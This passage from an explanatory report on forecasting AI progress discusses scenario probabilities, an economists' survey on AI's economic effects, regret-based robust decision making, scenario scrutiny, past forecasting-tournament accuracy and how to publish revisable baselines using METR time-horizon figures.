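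A stronger objection is that many scenarios overlap. Their probabilities should add up to 100% only if exactly one of them will happen. The British scenarios deliberately don't meet this condition, since the real future may combine parts of several or move from one into another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. In 2030, one forecaster could count that as continued progress and another as a stall.

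The appliedAI Institute's projections are easier to give probabilities to because they vary in only one respect. Forecasters can also ask which scenario the world will match most closely, so that even a mixed future counts towards one of them. It is usually better to give probabilities for a few measurable events in a detailed story than for the whole story. People can score "a 30% chance that unemployment exceeds 8% in 2030", but if the forecast were "a 30% chance of Transformation Economy", they would argue about whether it had happened.

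### What economists expect from rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Everyone first forecast the US economy, all things considered, and then gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030. They also forecast the economy conditional on each level.

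- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, writes prize-winning books and can work in any home or factory.

These levels describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. On average, economists gave the moderate level 47% and the rapid level 14%, which leaves 39% for the slow one.

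The median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run, so even a cautious user of this survey would start from a more optimistic baseline. The economists mostly expected AI to improve a great deal without transforming growth, because companies adopt technology slowly, the population is ageing, and power plants and data centres take years to build.

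Their forecasts for the rapid level were more dramatic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the research:

| | Recent level or overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year (forecast) | 3.5% a year |
| Size of the US economy in 2050 | $43.7 trillion (forecast) | $54.7 trillion |
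| Share of adults working or seeking work | 62.6% (2025) | 59.1% in 2030, 55% in 2050 |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | | 75% in 2030, 80% in 2050 |

Karger and colleagues report that experts as a whole forecast growth of around 4% under rapid progress. The economists attributed about half of the fall in the workforce, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They were very unsure of these estimates, with 80% intervals of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the workforce.

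Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how fast AI would improve. A rough calculation that treats the medians as if they were averages shows how this can be.

1. If growth is 3.5% under rapid progress and 2.5% overall, and rapid progress has a 14% chance, growth in the other cases must average about 2.3%.
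2. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% gives 0.5 × 3.5% + 0.5 × 2.3% = 2.9%.
3. Leaving the chance at 14% but using 7% growth, the top of the economists' interval, gives 0.14 × 7% + 0.86 × 2.3% = 3.0%.

More than tripling the chance of rapid progress changes the overall forecast about as much as doubling the growth that progress would bring. An analyst who wants a range of economic baselines has to vary both the chance and the growth.

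The survey is a little out of date. METR's figure of 27 hours, at a 50% success rate, is more than three working days, so AI has probably passed the software part of the slow scenario and is approaching that of the moderate one. The figure is little help with the other things the scenarios cover, such as robots, creativity and reliability, but somebody using the survey today should still give the slow scenario less than 39%.

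### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, puts off the question of likelihood for as long as possible. Analysts usually do it with a computer model:

1. They list the available plans and the things nobody can predict with confidence.
2. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those uncertain factors.
3. They look for the conditions that make a promising plan fail.
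4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any available plan would have achieved there. Suppose a ministry is choosing a retraining scheme for office workers. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of pounds.

| Scheme | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
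|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Large | −3 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Small, with an option to expand | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The small scheme's largest regret comes from rapid progress, where it achieves 4 and the large one would have achieved 12. The expandable scheme isn't the best choice in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 2 behind the best one. A ministry that wanted to avoid a serious mistake would choose it without assigning any probabilities to the futures.

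Probabilities can still change the answer. The next table shows the average benefit under the economists' figures (39%, 47% and 14%) and under the appliedAI Institute's (5%, 50% and 45%). The comparison is only an illustration because the two sources define their scenarios differently and cover different periods.

| Scheme | Economists' probabilities | appliedAI Institute's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
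| Small | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Large | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| Small, with an option to expand | 3.7 | 6.6 |

The expandable scheme does better with the economists' numbers and the large one does better with the institute's, but the ministry doesn't have to decide exactly who is right. If it thinks moderate and rapid progress are equally likely, the large scheme has the higher average only when the chance of slow progress is below about 27%. Officials may find it much easier to agree on whether the chance is above or below 27% than on an exact figure.

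Comparing plans by their largest regret also has a weakness: a very unlikely future counts as much as a likely one. An official who dislikes the expandable scheme could add an extreme future in which only the large scheme works. Deciding which futures to include therefore requires some judgement about likelihood, even if nobody writes it down as a percentage.

### Scenario scrutiny

A regret table also doesn't test whether its entries are right. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a way to test whether a plan would work. The plan's supporters have to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives.

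The ministry could try this with its expandable scheme under rapid progress:

- In January, companies start to lay off clerks.
- In April, official statistics show the layoffs, and in July ministers release the money.
- Colleges hire teachers and open their first courses the following January.
- The first graduates look for work that summer, 18 months after the layoffs began.

By then AI may be able to do the jobs they trained for, so the £10 billion benefit in the table looks doubtful. The ministry could pay colleges to keep places ready, or spend the money on income support. The ministry might not have noticed the problem if it had only compared totals.

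The AI Futures Project uses retraining as an example of a bad analogy. Workers displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of work, but AI that can do all knowledge work might soon take the new jobs too. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were more hopeful. Nearly 72% supported a retraining programme, which they thought would bring an extra 2.76 million people into the workforce by 2030 under rapid progress. But that would raise the share of adults in the workforce by only one percentage point, less than a third of the 3.5-point fall they expected in the same scenario.

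Writing a story can change the order of a plan's steps as well as its content. While drafting its own policy scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, but then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

A reader objected that the test expects governments to behave rationally, and pointed to President Trump's tariffs. A project author replied that a plan may rely on a leader acting against his own interests if its supporters can explain why he probably will (AI Futures Project). That seems fair, because the supporters then have to state the assumption openly.

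The method suits ambitious plans better than small ones. A modest liability law won't change the outcome of a story about a race to superintelligence, but it may still prevent other harms. The AI Futures Project suggests looking for a story in which such a law matters and then asking how likely that story is.

Writers can also become too attached to their stories, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail. A good story shows that a plan could work in one future, but the ministry would still need something like the regret table to see how the plan does in the others.

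### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 forecasters and subject experts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions by 2025. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

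| Result | Forecasters with excellent records | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 and $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. The participants expected too little from AI and too much from physical industrial equipment, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors.

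Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot. The median was probably a little better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

These results don't show that "no change" is a good baseline for AI. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that move slowly. It must have missed all four results in the table, since each was a large improvement. The institute's summary doesn't give the trend rule's score on the AI questions alone, so we can't tell whether that rule beat the experts on them.

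Cotra's forecast from January 2026 supports starting from a trend and adjusting it by judgement. Her guess of 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, was closer than the trend to METR's November figure. That figure comes from a different set of tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, and one forecast proves little. But predicting no change from January's level would have been far less accurate than either the guess or the trend.

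*AI 2027* is harder to score because its story of an intelligence explosion climaxes in late 2027, so the most important part can't yet be checked. Many readers have also taken the year in the title as a confident prediction. One of the authors has since said that the team published probabilities spread over several years, and recalled that his own median was 2028 and a co-author's was 2030 or 2032. A critic scoring the title and a supporter scoring the probabilities could therefore reach opposite verdicts. The authors' forecast of November 2026 is easier to score because it gives dates and an explicit condition.

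Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Someone who was right about mathematics tests in 2025 may deserve more trust about tests in 2027, but the record doesn't yet support trusting them more about human extinction.

For AI capability over the next year or two, the baseline to beat is that the recent trend continues. For things that change more slowly, such as how many companies use AI or what parliaments do about it, a forecast of almost no change is often competitive with expert opinion.

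### Writing down a baseline so that it can be revised

Anyone publishing a baseline for an AI claim can make it much easier to check with five steps:

1. Date it, and give the date of the newest evidence as well.
2. List what it holds fixed.
3. Report the conclusion under at least two alternatives.
4. Name the observations that would force a revision.
5. Keep the old version so that people can score it.

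One testable version of the claim that "by default, AI will be able to do a month's software work by the end of 2027" is that METR's 50% time horizon for the best public model will reach 167 hours, about one working month, by 31 December 2027.

The baseline dates from December 2026 and uses METR's November results, a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. Giving both dates is useful because evidence can become outdated before publication. The OECD scenarios, for example, came out in February 2026 with evidence from October 2025, and by February the best model's estimated horizon was already 12 hours.

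This baseline holds the doubling time fixed at 3.6 months. It also assumes that METR keeps using comparable tasks, that no government or group of companies imposes a long pause, and that no shortage of chips or money slows development. Models and training methods can change, because they have changed throughout the trend.

**Alternatives.** The claim is true under some reasonable baselines and false under others:

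| Baseline | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | True |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, starting from 3.6 months | November 2027 | True |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, after a six-month halt with no catching up | March 2028 | False |
| Doubling every seven months | June 2028 | False |

An honest summary would be that AI reaches the milestone in time if the recent pace roughly continues, but not if progress returns to its older pace or developers stop for six months. This is less quotable than the original claim, but an employer can use it to decide which news to watch for.

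A sensible rule is to abandon the faster horizon trend if two leading models in a row score below 50 hours after May 2027. In that month the horizon should be about 86 hours on the faster trend and 49 on the slower one, and METR's error bars are so wide that a single model at 60 hours would fit both. A joint pause of more than three months or a new set of METR tasks should also trigger a revision. The appliedAI Institute recommends revisiting its assumptions every year, but a list of triggers is safer because the horizon grows tenfold in a year at METR's latest pace.

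The archive of the old version should include the data as well as the forecast, because data change too, and anyone scoring a scenario needs to know which figures it started from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Hobbs and colleagues had used GPT-5's old figure of 137 minutes. With the new one, their stalled scenario would have stopped at about seven hours instead of a little over four and a half, before rounding.

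Keeping old versions also prevents forecasters from claiming credit for late corrections. Suppose someone gives the claim a 60% chance in December 2026 and raises it to 90% the following August, after a strong new model comes out. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the claim comes true, the first forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the second (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. An employer deciding in December whether to hire programmers had only the first forecast, so that is the one to use when judging whether the forecaster's advice was useful.
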